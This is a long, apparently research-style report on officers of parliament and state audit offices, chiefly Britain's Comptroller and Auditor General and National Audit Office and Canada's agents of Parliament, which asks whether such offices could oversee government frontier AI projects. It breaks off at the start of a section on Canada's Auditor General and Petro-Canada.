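# Officers of parliament and audit offices in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, and whether they offer a model for overseeing AI

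## What an officer of parliament is

An officer of parliament holds a public office created by statute, reports to the legislature and does not take direction from a minister. Examples include Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who is the state auditor, New Zealand's Ombudsman and Canada's Privacy Commissioner. These officers examine the government's accounts, investigate complaints about officials, or oversee a single subject such as access to government records, and they tell parliament what they find. The title is used in Britain and in countries that took their form of government from it.

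### Ministers in parliament

In the Westminster system, voters elect the members of one house of parliament, and the party or parties with that house's support form the government. Ministers sit in parliament and hold office only while the elected house supports them. In a presidential system, voters elect the president separately, and the legislature cannot end the president's term with a vote of no confidence. Norton (2022), in *Is the Westminster System of Government Alive and Well?*, counts Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as Westminster systems, but concedes that scholars disagree about what qualifies a country as one. Meg Russell and Ruxandra Serban, whose survey Norton disputes, reviewed 239 texts on the subject and found a full definition in only 16 per cent.

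Ministers are also bound by ministerial responsibility, the rule that they answer to parliament for what their departments do. If a weapons programme runs over budget, members question the minister in public, and the minister has to reply. Norton sees this as the strength of the system, because one government is responsible for policy, and voters know which one it is and can vote it out. In 1993 Canadian voters cut the governing Progressive Conservatives from 169 seats to two.

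Between elections the arrangement is weaker. The government usually commands a majority in the house, and according to Norton, members of that majority vote with their party mostly out of loyalty, even when nobody threatens to punish them. The opposition gets to speak and "may win the argument, but not the vote". Committees that investigate the government can draw attention to a failure, but they cannot refuse the government anything. Ministers have to worry about their own backbenchers, the members of the governing party who hold no ministerial post, and Norton thinks most of the real accountability comes from them. But backbenchers also want their side to win the next election, which gives them little reason to look for its mistakes. So the government normally leads the body that is supposed to check it. Minority governments are more exposed, and they are fairly common in Westminster countries.

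Even a house made up entirely of independents would struggle to inspect a modern state. De Vrieze (2019), in *Independent oversight institutions and regulatory agencies, and their relationship to parliament*, a study for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), cites an official count of more than 450 British public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. Members of parliament examine policies from time to time and in general terms, while a watchdog with specialist staff and a legal mandate can do so continuously. Such a watchdog answers to parliament because, De Vrieze adds, ministers cannot supervise a body whose job is to oversee the executive.

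### A title without an agreed definition

For most of its history, the phrase "officer of parliament" meant the people who keep a parliament running. Bell's *Agents of Parliament* traces the clerks back to 1363. Newer watchdogs later took the same title, and its use has been inconsistent since. Ferguson's *Parliament's Watchdogs* (2010) points out that Erskine May, the standard manual of British parliamentary procedure, describes who holds the title without defining it. The description covers the Speaker, the Clerk of the House, senior staff and statutory officers such as the auditor.

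Canada has two names for the watchdogs. The Privy Council Office, the department that serves the cabinet, calls them "agents of Parliament" and keeps "officer" for the clerks and their colleagues. The Library of Parliament calls the watchdogs officers. No federal statute settles the matter, so the library's researchers work from criteria. According to HillNotes' *To Be or Not to Be an Officer of Parliament*, an explainer from the library, people usually apply four:

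- parliament has a part in the appointment;
- parliament has a part in removal;
- the statute that creates the office fixes the term;
- the officer can report directly to parliament.

*Appointment of Officers of Parliament* (Barnes, 2025), also written for the library, uses a stricter list of six criteria. It adds independence from the government of the day and specifies that the Governor in Council (in practice the cabinet, acting in the Crown's name) makes the appointment. Nine Canadian offices qualify, although the Chief Electoral Officer fails if the criteria are read literally, because the House of Commons itself makes that appointment by resolution. The looser list of four fits all nine better.

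Other countries apply the term to different offices. According to De Vrieze, Britain's parliament uses it for three watchdogs: the Comptroller and Auditor General, the Parliamentary Ombudsman and the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards. New Zealand has had criteria for creating officers since 1989 and deliberately keeps their number small. Ferguson notes that New Zealanders have called, without success, for the same status for the Human Rights Commissioner and the police complaints body, among others. The label alone is therefore a weak guide to how well the law protects a particular office.

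The watchdogs also need some independence from parliament itself. HillNotes argues that an officer who worked under a committee's direction would lose the public's trust, and committees in Westminster houses often have a government majority. The Public Accounts Committee's *Fifteenth Report* records that British statute gives the Comptroller and Auditor General "complete discretion in the discharge of his functions", even against the House of Commons.

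### Auditors, ombudsmen and specialist commissioners

WFD's *Guide for Parliaments* (2021) recounts that independent scrutiny began mainly with public money and later spread to human rights, the environment and corruption. Canada created its independent Auditor General in 1878, after the Pacific Scandal had brought down John A. Macdonald's government. Until then the auditor had worked inside the Department of Finance. A modern state auditor checks that the government's accounts are accurate and that departments spent money on what parliament approved. The auditor also carries out performance audits, which examine whether departments used the money economically, efficiently and effectively. Ferguson points out that by reporting to parliament, the auditor shows that parliament has the right to control public spending.

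An ombudsman investigates complaints from people who believe an official has treated them unfairly. New Zealand's Ombudsman, created in 1962, was the first office that the country's law called an officer of Parliament. Ferguson describes the role as an extension of what members of parliament already do for constituents, and of the old right to petition parliament. Canada has no general federal ombudsman, and Bell reports that the scholar Peter Aucoin suggested this helps explain why the federal auditor's work now extends so far.

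Specialist commissioners are each responsible for one subject or one law. Canada has the most, with commissioners for official languages, privacy, access to information, lobbying, conflicts of interest and wrongdoing in the public service. Their reach varies. Canada's Privacy Commissioner handles complaints about private companies as well as federal agencies. Britain's Commissioner for Standards examines the conduct of members of the House of Commons, not the government. The House's *Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards* (1995), the order that set up the post, defines this role and allows the House to dismiss the commissioner by resolution.

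Bell argues that such commissioners place a value, such as bilingualism or open records, above party politics, and that many of them end up campaigning for it. Commissioners have asked parliament to amend the laws they apply, and a Privacy Commissioner's office helped get privacy law extended to business, which doubled the office's mandate. Bell considers this healthy, but it means that readers of a specialist commissioner's reports need to take the commissioner's cause into account.

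Two Canadian officers do not fit well into any of these groups. The Chief Electoral Officer runs elections, and the Parliamentary Budget Officer estimates the cost of policies, including campaign promises when parties ask.

### Influence without command

Officers of parliament generally cannot enforce their findings, so they report them and rely on the house to press for a remedy. Ferguson explains that this restraint stops an unelected officer from usurping the role of elected members.

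Even so, some Canadian scholars think the officers have gone too far. Bell reports that S. L. Sutherland objected when the Auditor General, in the annual report for 2000, asserted a right of Canadians to control how the state collects and uses public funds. Sutherland argued that only elected representatives, not citizens or a popular auditor, may hold the government responsible. Aucoin worried more narrowly about performance audits, in which the auditor judges how far a policy has achieved its aims. He thought parties could legitimately disagree about that, whereas checking the government's accounts supports ministerial responsibility.

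Bell, whose article asks whether such officers amount to a new branch of government, argues that publishing a finding gives them influence, while power stays with members, who decide what to do next and can vote the government out. Bell adds that parliament can always rewrite the statute and take its authority back. This seems to answer the constitutional objection, but it also brings back the original difficulty, because a majority that prefers not to act can ignore a damning report or rewrite the statute.

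### Legislative custody

Legislative custody means placing an oversight body under the legislature, which then controls some or all of its appointment, funding, reporting line and removal. Custody is often partial. For example, Hansard (2001) records a parliamentary answer in which a junior British minister described the Parliamentary Ombudsman as independent of government, then set out the minister's own responsibility for reforming the ombudsman system.

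A watchdog can have some protection from ministers without being an officer of Parliament. New Zealand has a class of bodies that belong to the executive but that ministers may not direct on policy. Ferguson cites the lawyer Robert Buchanan's view that a body should not become an officer of Parliament merely to gain independence. But these executive bodies still depend on ministers for their money, which is the best argument for moving a watchdog to the legislature.

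The argument against officers of parliament is that a legislature can fail to protect them. In written evidence to a British parliamentary committee in September 2023, Robert Hazell gave the example of the Electoral Commission, which answers to a committee chaired by the Speaker. In 2021 that committee declined to reappoint the commission's chair, Sir John Holmes, because of the commission's enforcement action over the Brexit referendum. The Speaker had also, against earlier practice, let the government hold a majority on the committee. *Independent Officers of Parliament* (2017) points to evidence that some Westminster-style parliaments, particularly in Australia, are unable or unwilling to protect their officers.

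Artificial intelligence raises the same problem. Suppose a government builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, or takes control of a company that does. Ministers would decide what the system was for, their officials would run it, and their majority in parliament would normally back them. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but it is part of a ministry and is not a regulator. An officer of parliament is an obvious candidate to inspect the system from outside the government, provided the officer could get into the building, understand what was there, and keep the post after reporting something unwelcome.

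### Seven questions to ask of any office

Scholars have drawn up several tests for offices like these. Ferguson uses five measures of independence from the political scientist Paul Thomas, and Bell puts eight questions to the statutes. Bell's eight cover appointment, tenure, removal, reporting, budgets, staff and salary. An officer could pass every one of them and still have no right to see a document. Thomas does ask about access to information, but neither list asks whether the officer can halt anything, which matters a great deal if the thing under inspection is dangerous. Seven questions cover the ground:

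1. Who appoints the officer? For Canada's Auditor General, the cabinet makes the formal choice after consulting the other parties' leaders, and both houses must approve it.
2. For how long? The Canadian auditor serves ten years and most of the commissioners seven. Renewal matters as much as length, since an officer who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Canada's Chief Electoral Officer cannot have one.
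3. Who can remove the officer? Some statutes require a vote of both houses and others a vote of one. A government with a majority may be able to win either.
4. Who sets the budget? Even within one country the answer can differ. De Vrieze notes that a parliamentary commission sets the budget of Britain's audit office, while the Ombudsman negotiates a grant with the Treasury.
5. What may the officer see? An access right is a legal power to demand documents and explanations. An officer without one sees what a department chooses to hand over.
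6. To whom does the officer report? A report that goes straight to the Speaker reaches members without passing through a minister's hands. The head of Canada's Public Service Commission, at the time Bell wrote, had to report through a minister, who then had 15 days to put the report before Parliament.
7. Can the officer stop anything, or only report? Most can only report. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General is a partial exception, because departments need that officer's authorisation before they can draw public money.

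## Britain: the Comptroller and Auditor General and the National Audit Office

Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General has two jobs. As Comptroller, the officer authorises public money to leave the government's main account, and as Auditor, examines what departments did with it. Gareth Davies has held the post since June 2019. He leads the National Audit Office (NAO), which has about 1,100 staff, and reports to the House of Commons, where the cross-party Public Accounts Committee uses his reports to question senior officials. The post dates from 1866, but Parliament wrote most of the present rules for it in 2011, after a scandal over a previous holder's expenses.

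### The Acts of 1866 and 1983

The Exchequer and Audit Departments Act 1866 combined the offices of the Comptroller General of the Exchequer, who had controlled the issue of public money, and the Commissioners of Audit, who had examined the accounts. William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted a complete yearly cycle in which the Commons would vote money for a stated purpose, the new Comptroller and Auditor General would release it, and each department would account for what it spent. The same officer would then check those accounts and send the results to the Public Accounts Committee, which the Commons had set up in 1861.

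For more than a century afterwards, the auditor depended on the Treasury, one of the departments under audit, for staff. Auditors had also begun to ask whether departments spent money well, though no statute clearly allowed them to.

The National Audit Act 1983, which started as a backbencher's bill, dealt with both problems. It made the Comptroller and Auditor General an officer of the House of Commons and replaced the old Exchequer and Audit Department with the NAO. It also gave performance audits, which the British call value-for-money studies, a statutory basis. The Act created the Public Accounts Commission, a separate body from the Public Accounts Committee, to remove the auditor's budget from Treasury control. The Commission's nine members, all MPs, are the committee's chair, the Leader of the House (who is a minister) and seven others who are not ministers.

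### Sir John Bourn's expenses

The 1983 Act freed the auditor from the Treasury but gave almost nobody else the power to refuse him. Sir John Bourn took up the post in 1988, and the law set no end date for his appointment. In 2007 the press published details of his expenses, which included first-class flights, expensive restaurant meals and foreign trips on which his wife joined him at public expense. The NAO said the spending was within its rules. But Bourn ran the organisation himself, and it was unclear who inside it could have refused him. He announced his retirement that October and left in January 2008.

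The affair embarrassed the NAO because its job was to audit how others spent money. The Commission asked John Tiner, a former chief executive of the Financial Services Authority, to review how the NAO governed itself. He recommended creating a board with a majority of outsiders and appointing the auditor for a fixed term. Gordon Brown's government put the changes into a constitutional bill but dropped them shortly before the 2010 election. The next government enacted them in the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*.

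The Act's drafters had to control the auditor's spending without giving anyone influence over the auditor's findings, so they separated the two. The Act made the NAO a corporate body with a board of nine: five non-executive members, three employees and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who is its chief executive but does not chair it. If the board's rules set a quorum, a meeting meets it only when non-executives outnumber the other members present. The board oversees resources, but the auditor alone decides whether and how to carry out a performance audit.

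The board also cannot withhold resources from an audit it dislikes. It must supply whatever the auditor requires, up to a yearly maximum set in a strategy that the board and the auditor prepare together and the Commission approves. A board that wanted less auditing could insist on a lower maximum, so the arrangement depends on the Commission siding with the auditor when it should. According to the National Audit Office's *Governance of the NAO*, the board must also agree a code of practice on how it works with the auditor, subject to the Commission's approval.

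The House and the Crown appoint the board's chair in the same way as they appoint the auditor. Dame Fiona Reynolds leaves the position in January 2027, and the National Audit Office has announced Michael Jary as her successor. The Commission appoints the other non-executives from names the chair puts forward, and can keep asking for another name until it is satisfied.

### Appointment, pay and removal

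The King appoints the Comptroller and Auditor General after the Commons passes a motion for an address, which is a formal request to the Crown. The Prime Minister moves the motion, and the 2011 Act allows this only if the chair of the Public Accounts Committee agrees. By long-standing practice the chair comes from the opposition. The current chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, is a Conservative, and the government is Labour.

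A candidate therefore needs the agreement of both politicians. This is a much stronger safeguard than a vote of the House alone, which a government with a majority would expect to win. The Prime Minister still controls the timing, because nobody else may move the motion and the section on appointments sets no deadline.

The appointment lasts ten years and cannot be renewed, so Davies's term runs to 2029. Under the Act, a former Comptroller and Auditor General may not hold a Crown appointment, work for a body that the office audits, or sell services to the government for two years after leaving. This prevents a minister from immediately rewarding a lenient auditor with a job. The only exceptions are the equivalent audit posts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

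Removing the Comptroller and Auditor General requires an address from both houses of Parliament. The Act lists no grounds, so in theory the houses could dismiss an auditor for a damning report. But the government would need the support of the House of Lords, where no party has a majority. The same rule applies to the chair of the NAO's board. The Commission can dismiss the other non-executive members without a vote in either house, but only for listed reasons such as bankruptcy, misconduct or three months' unapproved absence.

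The Prime Minister and the committee's chair also agree on the auditor's pay before the appointment begins. They may include a formula for later increases, but no part of the pay can depend on performance. The money comes directly from the Consolidated Fund, the government's current account, so ministers cannot threaten it in the annual spending votes. Davies's salary was between £235,000 and £240,000 in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), and he waived his pension when he took the post.

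In law, the auditor, the NAO and its employees are not servants or agents of the Crown. The employees are not civil servants, although the NAO must consider keeping their terms broadly in line with civil service terms. The auditor may not sit in the House of Lords or hold any other office filled by Crown appointment, and staff may not hold such an office either. These rules matter because the NAO audits the civil service, and an official on loan from a department would eventually have to return to it.

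### How the Commission settles the budget

The NAO's budget is set outside the Spending Review, in which departments bargain with the Treasury for money. Under the 2011 Act, the NAO and the Comptroller and Auditor General jointly prepare an estimate and submit it to the Public Accounts Commission. The Commission reviews the estimate, makes any changes it sees fit, and lays it before the House. It must consider any advice from the Treasury or the Public Accounts Committee but does not have to follow it.

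In its latest request, published in February, the National Audit Office (2026) asked for £112.9 million in net resources for 2026-27. That was £0.7 million more than the year before, but 1.5 per cent less after inflation. The Public Accounts Committee questioned Davies about it on 12 February. Clive Betts, a Labour member, pointed out that departments often promise to do more for less and that it "has not always gone well". Davies replied that new audit software, lower sickness absence and rent from spare floors of the London building would cover the difference, and that the plan counted only savings he was sure of.

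Clifton-Brown (2026) told the Commission in a letter of the same day, *National Audit Office proposed Main Estimate 2026–27*, that his committee considered the plans appropriate. HM Treasury gave its view in *Letter from the Treasury Officer of Accounts to the Chair* (2026), dated 4 March. Members took further evidence on 21 April (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence transcript*, 2026), and the estimate went to the printers the next day.

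The final document from the National Audit Office (2026) gives the same £112.9 million, plus £4.5 million for capital spending. The work itself costs £153.2 million. Audit fees and rent cover £40.3 million of that, and Parliament pays the rest.

So the Treasury can comment on its auditor's budget but cannot set it, and the auditor asked for a sum in February and got it in April. However, the auditor had requested a real-terms cut that year, so the approval is weak evidence that the procedure protects its budget. The House still has to vote the money, and the government usually has a majority there. But members of the Commission would have to impose any cut in their own names, after a public hearing.

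### The Comptroller: releasing the money

Most tax revenue goes into the Consolidated Fund, which the Treasury runs through an account at the Bank of England. Payments from it came to £915.8 billion in 2025-26, according to HM Treasury's *Consolidated Fund Annual Report and Account 2025-26* (2026). Departments received £840.6 billion of that. Most of the rest went on debt interest and on "standing services", payments that Parliament has authorised permanently so that it need not vote on them each year. These include judges' salaries and the Comptroller's pay.

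None of this money can leave the fund until the Comptroller grants the Treasury a credit, meaning an authorisation to draw on the account. The National Audit Office's *Request for information about 'Credit to Bank of England'* (2024), a reply to a member of the public, explains the routine:

1. The Treasury asks the NAO's Exchequer Section to grant a credit for a particular payment.
2. Staff there check that the payment falls within what the relevant statute allows.
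3. If it does, they approve the request, and the Treasury sends payment instructions to the Bank.
4. At the end of the day, the Comptroller or a senior NAO director signs a statement of all the credits, which goes to the Bank as confirmation.

The Bank also sends the Comptroller a daily account of what it has paid out, and the Treasury sends a daily statement of what each payment to departments was for. The Comptroller can then compare the two.

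This power makes the British auditor a partial exception to the rule that officers of parliament can only report, but the check covers only legality. Under the original wording of 1866, the Comptroller granted a credit "if satisfied of the correctness" of the Treasury's request. An amendment in force since 2001 removed those words, and under the current wording the Comptroller "shall" grant the credit on receiving the request. NAO staff still examine each request, but a Comptroller who thought a lawful project was reckless would have no ground for refusing.

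The power is limited further because Parliament votes money to departments in large blocks. The Ministry of Defence alone drew £60.9 billion in 2025-26. The Comptroller would not normally receive a separate request for a single project. If a government paid for a frontier AI programme out of an existing defence or science budget, the Comptroller would release the money with the rest of that budget. The power would matter only if ministers tried to spend without Parliament's authority, or beyond it.

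### The Auditor: checking the accounts

About two-thirds of the NAO's work is financial audit, which the law requires it to do. In 2025-26 it certified 413 sets of accounts, including those of every central government department. The auditor gives an opinion on whether each set is true and fair and, for most, a "regularity" opinion on whether the money went where Parliament intended. If something is wrong, the auditor qualifies the opinion, publicly stating that readers should not rely on some part of the accounts. Davies issued 23 qualified opinions that year.

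The audits also lead departments to correct their accounts before publication. During the audits for 2024-25, 17 major departments adjusted the value of their assets and liabilities by £21.2 billion. The Environment Agency, however, spent several years reforming how it valued its flood defences, in response to repeated criticism from auditors, before the auditor lifted the qualification on its accounts. The National Audit Office says the better records have also improved the agency's advice to the public about flood risk.

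HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* set out the procedure when a department overspends. The Public Accounts Committee examines why the department broke its limit and tells the House whether it objects to making good the excess. Parliament then has to vote the extra money. The department has already spent it by then, so the sanction is mostly embarrassment.

### The path of a performance audit

Performance audits take up only about 22 per cent of the NAO's work, but they attract most of the attention. The NAO published 61 value-for-money reports in 2025-26, including shorter investigations and collections of lessons learned. Their subjects ranged from driving tests to the F-35 fighter. In other years the NAO has looked at the government's use of AI.

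One investigation concerned Northeye, a former prison in East Sussex that the Home Office bought to house asylum seekers. The Comptroller and Auditor General chooses such subjects. The law requires the officer to consider proposals from the Public Accounts Committee, but nobody can order an audit or forbid one. Davies told the committee's February hearing that his staff look for subjects where public money is most at risk and where a report could do the most good, rather than taking departments in turn (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

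The auditors then collect documents, interview officials and send a draft report to the department. The two sides go through it until they agree on the facts, but the auditor decides the conclusions, and the department does not have to agree with them. This process can be slow, and it gives officials advance notice of the criticism and a chance to haggle over the wording. But it also means that the permanent secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, cannot escape a question at the committee's hearing by disputing the figures.

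The 2024 Northeye report found that the Home Office had skipped some of its established procedures and had sought an exemption from the Cabinet Office's approval process for buying property. The approval request, which officials submitted late, identified significant risks, including the contamination that eventually made the site unusable.

The Public Accounts Committee followed the report with its own inquiry. The committee's witnesses are normally officials, not ministers. Each department has an accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary, who is personally answerable to Parliament for how the department handles public money. Questioning that person keeps the hearing on how the department carried out a policy rather than whether the policy was right. Members of the governing party can also join in more easily, since they are not attacking their own minister.

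The Public Accounts Committee, for example, took about four months to report on the National Audit Office's *Audit insights* (2026), published in January. *Audit insights* drew together lessons from a year of financial audits, so it was not a performance audit, but it went through the committee in the same way. Members held a hearing on 19 March. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) for that day lists James Bowler, the Treasury's permanent secretary, and the head of the Environment Agency among the witnesses, with Davies in attendance. The committee published its *Second Report* (2026) on 22 May.

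The government replies to each committee report in a Treasury Minute, usually within two months. It has to say whether it accepts each recommendation and, if so, when it will act. In the Northeye case, the Home Office has told the NAO that future purchases of asylum accommodation will go through a staged process, with a business case and formal approval before it buys anything.

That is a real improvement, though it came after the Home Office had bought the site. A performance audit usually examines a decision that officials have already taken, and its findings help them make the next one better. This is tolerable for a building, but would be less so for a project where the first mistake could be very harmful, as many people believe is true of frontier AI.

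### What the auditor may see

For performance audits, the 1983 Act gives the auditor the right to see, at any reasonable time, the documents that an examination reasonably requires, and to demand explanations from whoever holds them. The right covers papers in the custody or control of the body under examination. The Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000 gives similar powers for financial audits. A body cannot refuse access because the papers are embarrassing or commercially confidential.

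These powers extend to some sensitive organisations. The NAO lists among its results for 2025 £11.9 million that the Atomic Weapons Establishment recovered after auditors found it had overpaid VAT. Secrecy can still prevent parliamentary scrutiny in other ways, as the Chevaline and Zircon defence projects showed.

The 1983 Act also bars the auditor from questioning the merits of a department's policy objectives. At Northeye, the NAO could examine how the Home Office bought the site but not whether the government should house asylum seekers in such places. The rule addresses the concern that an unelected officer might take over the work of elected members, and it makes departments more willing to accept the audit. Under the same rule, the auditor of a state AI project could examine whether it had kept to its budget and its own safety plan, but ministers and the House would decide whether the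 government should be building the system at all.

The Comptroller and Auditor General has little power to examine private companies. The 1983 Act covers departments and certain public bodies funded mainly by public money, and a firm does not become one of these by selling to the government. A 2003 order lets auditors see some records held by contractors and grant recipients, and many government contracts include a clause to the same effect, but this access covers only records related to the public money the company received.

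The Treasury can make an order that brings a state-owned company into the auditor's remit. The NAO has recently taken on the audits of several train operators, either through such orders or by agreement, as the government has nationalised them. It expects to add Great British Energy, a state energy company, in 2026-27. The NAO could take on the audit of a nationalised AI developer in the same way, but if that required a Treasury order, a minister would have to decide to make it.

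Even then, the auditor would have a right to documents and explanations, which suits accounts, contracts and minutes but does not obviously include a right to run experiments on an AI model, which is how specialists find out what it can do. An auditor with only this power could read a developer's test results but might have to take the developer's word that the tests were good.

### Who measures the results

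The NAO estimates that its work produced £2.6 billion of financial benefit in 2025, or about £24 for every £1 of its net cost, against a target of £15. The year before, it reported £5.3 billion, or £53 for every £1. One or two large items can double or halve the total, so readers can conclude little from a single year's figure.

The NAO makes the calculation itself. To count a benefit, its staff must show that the work helped to cause it, that it has already happened and that they can value it from reliable evidence. They then decide how much of the credit to take:

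- 100 per cent if the department would not have acted otherwise;
- 50 per cent if the NAO encouraged it to act, although it may already have known of the problem;
- 25 per cent if the NAO added momentum to work already under way.

A panel of senior NAO staff approves each claim, and the NAO asks the department to confirm the data and the sums. Crowe, the accountancy firm that audits the NAO, then reviews the whole statement for the Public Accounts Commission. For 2025 it found the claims "reasonably stated".

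Crowe's opinion covers whether the NAO applied its own method properly. The method itself is the difficult part, because every claim depends on a guess about what would have happened without the auditors. The second-largest item for 2025, worth £443 million, is fraud and error that the government avoided when it helped households and firms with energy bills. The NAO had published advice on designing such schemes, and only 0.7 per cent of the payments were fraudulent or mistaken. The NAO compared this rate with 4.6 per cent for COVID-19 business grants and used the difference to value its own contribution. It concedes that the schemes differed. Officials who had lived through the pandemic might also have been more careful even without the NAO's advice.

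The Treasury rejected two other items outright. The NAO had spent years pressing for a proper evaluation of certain tax reliefs. The government later cut them, and the NAO claimed £635 million of the resulting revenue. The Treasury and the tax authority objected that Parliament had made the change through legislation, as a matter of policy. The NAO kept the items in its total and printed the objection in a note. Without them, the benefit falls to just under £2 billion, or about £18 for every £1, which still beats the target. The dispute does the NAO some credit, since it shows that departments do not accept its figures automatically. It also shows how hard it is to separate an audit from policy once the audit has an effect.

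The record on recommendations is easier to check. Between April 2019 and March 2025, the NAO made 1,716 recommendations in its value-for-money and related work. By its own count, the government accepted 1,655 (96 per cent) in full or in part and had implemented 1,178 (69 per cent), with work continuing on another 401. The implementation rate is the better guide, because a department can accept a recommendation without acting on it. But the rate gives equal weight to small changes, such as a new form, and large ones, such as a rebuilt programme.

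The NAO also surveys the people it deals with. In the latest round, 72 per cent of senior officials in audited bodies agreed that it helps to bring about beneficial change. Among members of parliament, 64 per cent agreed that the NAO engages with them effectively to influence such change, below its target of 70 per cent.

Some members want the audits to have harsher consequences. At the February hearing, Rupert Lowe complained that officials appear before the committee, "disappear for a year" and come back with the same problems. He suggested a smaller, more aggressive NAO that did fewer audits in more depth, and he wanted people to be sacked when departments failed. Davies answered that performance audits already work much as Lowe wished, on a budget of over £20 million to cover about a trillion pounds of spending. He believes that years of reports on HS2, the troubled high-speed railway,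 led the government to set up better controls for the new nuclear power station at Sizewell, though he added that those controls are still unproven. He did not take up the suggestion about sackings, which an auditor has no power to order.

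## Canada: the Auditor General and the other agents of Parliament

Canada has nine federal officers of parliament, three times as many as Britain. The cabinet still selects most of them, and ministers still handle most of their budgets, so their independence depends heavily on custom and on the damage a government would suffer if it were caught interfering. In the 1980s a cabinet withheld papers from the Auditor General, and the Supreme Court left the remedy to the House of Commons, where the cabinet controlled a majority. Twenty years later the Auditor General's office published an audit that helped bring down a government.

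### The nine offices

Eight of the nine already existed when Chaplin (2009), in *Officers of Parliament*, examined how they fit into the constitution. With the year in which each office took its present form, they are:

- the Auditor General (1878), who audits the government's accounts and examines how well departments run their programmes;
- the Chief Electoral Officer (1920), who runs federal elections and administers the rules on political money;
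- the Commissioner of Official Languages (1970), who checks that federal institutions treat English and French equally;
- the Information Commissioner (1983), who investigates complaints from people whom the government has refused records;
- the Privacy Commissioner (1983), who oversees how federal agencies and businesses handle personal information;
- the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner (2007), who applies conflict rules to ministers and members of the House of Commons;
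- the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner (2007), who investigates wrongdoing that public servants report and protects them from reprisals;
- the Commissioner of Lobbying (2008), who keeps the register of lobbyists and investigates breaches of the rules;
- the Parliamentary Budget Officer (2017), who estimates what policies will cost.

The last four come from the Federal Accountability Act of 2006, which a new Conservative government passed after the sponsorship scandal. The Act also standardised most of the rules on appointment and removal.

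| Office | Who must approve the appointment | Term | Who must request removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General | Both houses | 10 years, not renewable | Both houses |
| Chief Electoral Officer | House of Commons, which makes the appointment itself | 10 years, not renewable | Both houses |
| Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner | House of Commons | 7 years, renewable | House of Commons |
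| The other six | Both houses | 7 years, renewable | Both houses |

The cabinet can remove an officer only "for cause", and only after the house or houses have asked for it in an address. Chaplin notes that the wording leaves open whether the cabinet needs a reason of its own or whether the address is enough. The two officers who got into serious trouble, in 2003 and 2010, both resigned before anyone had to settle the question.

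The Ethics Commissioner, who investigates ministers, is the most vulnerable of the nine agents to dismissal, because a government with a majority in the Commons could win the dismissal vote. To dismiss most of the others, it would also need the Senate's approval. Governments appoint senators, but most current senators sit outside the party caucuses.

### How the cabinet chooses

The government finds a candidate and consults the leaders of the recognised parties. It then sends the name to a committee, and thirty days later the House can vote on a motion to ratify it. If the motion passes, and the Senate agrees where the law requires it, the cabinet makes the appointment.

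The party leaders have no veto like the one the chair of the Public Accounts Committee holds in Britain. A Canadian prime minister must ask for the opposition's opinion but may ignore it. Chaplin expects a government that did so to face political consequences, but no legal ones. She also notes that the procedure spreads the blame for a bad choice, since ministers can say the other parties went along with it.

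In May 2017 Justin Trudeau's government nominated Madeleine Meilleur, a former Liberal minister in Ontario, as Commissioner of Official Languages. Opposition parties objected to her party ties and complained that the consultation had been a formality. The Liberals had the votes to approve her in the Commons, but she withdrew the following month. A nominee with less obvious ties to the governing party might have been approved.

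In a 2018 report, the Public Policy Forum, a think tank, recommended that the Prime Minister's Office and the Privy Council Office have no part in choosing officers of Parliament, and that legislators make the choice, aiming for all-party support. It also recommended a single term of five to ten years, so that officers would not be tempted to please a government in the hope of reappointment. Neither recommendation has become federal law.

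### Who controls the money

For accounting purposes, most of the nine offices are government departments. As Chaplin explains, each has an "appropriate minister", who must approve its spending estimate before it goes to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls departmental spending. The Auditor General's minister is the Minister of Finance, whose department she audits. The main exceptions are the Ethics Commissioner and the Parliamentary Budget Officer, whose estimates go through the Speakers.

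The Auditor General has some protections that the other agents of Parliament lack. She hires her own staff, and the law ties her salary to that of a Supreme Court judge, whereas the cabinet sets the pay of the ethics, integrity and lobbying commissioners. She also has a statutory right to report to the House if she considers her budget inadequate, and Chaplin found no other officer with the same statutory right.

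Officers have complained about this arrangement for decades. Bell records that more than one Auditor General worried about ministers using money to influence audits. John Reid, the Information Commissioner, wrote in his 2005 annual report that control of his budget gave the government control over his effectiveness, and added, "So much for independence!" Another former officer told the Public Policy Forum that the government cut his budget by 30 per cent soon after his office opened. He protested in public and got the money back.

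In 2005 the House tried a better system, in which an advisory panel of 13 members from all parties, chaired by the Speaker, heard the officers' funding requests and recommended a sum to the Treasury Board. The board accepted every recommendation but one. William Corbett, a former Clerk of the House, evaluated the panel in 2008, judged it a success and urged the House to make it permanent.

The House did not, and in 2011 Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who had just won a majority after five years in a minority, stopped asking for the panel's advice. One former officer told the Public Policy Forum that the idea of a committee acting independently of the party in power "went out the door". Another said that members lost interest because the work brought them no political reward. Both explanations are probably true. The panel was an informal experiment, so ministers could end it by no longer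 consulting it. Britain's Public Accounts Commission does much the same job, but it exists by statute, and a government would have to pass a bill to abolish it.

The next open dispute came in 2019. Sylvain Ricard, then interim Auditor General, told members that his office had asked for another $10.8 million and received none of it in that year's budget, so it dropped planned audits, including one on cyber security. The office got a permanent increase the next year, after the government had lost its majority and the pandemic had given the auditors far more to examine.

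The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) provides for $136.4 million and 750 staff, compared with the equivalent of 780 full-time staff in 2023–24. It plans about 100 financial audits alongside the performance audits. The government did not ask the office to take part in its Comprehensive Expenditure Review, which seeks savings across departments, but Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, chose to "respect the spirit of the exercise" by making targeted reductions and moving money within her existing budget. The main funding request is about 0.1 per cent higher than the year before, which is a cut after inflation, and planned spending falls to $134.6 million in 2027–28.

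Hogan may simply think that auditors should practise the thrift they recommend to others. But her estimate goes through the Finance Minister, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether she is being thrifty or being cautious with the minister.

The plan also shows that a prime minister can unintentionally disrupt the auditor's finances by advising prorogation, which ends a session of Parliament and halts the business of both houses. Spending fell in 2024–25 mainly because the office made temporary cuts when a prorogation left its funding uncertain.

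### What the Auditor General asked about Petro-Canada

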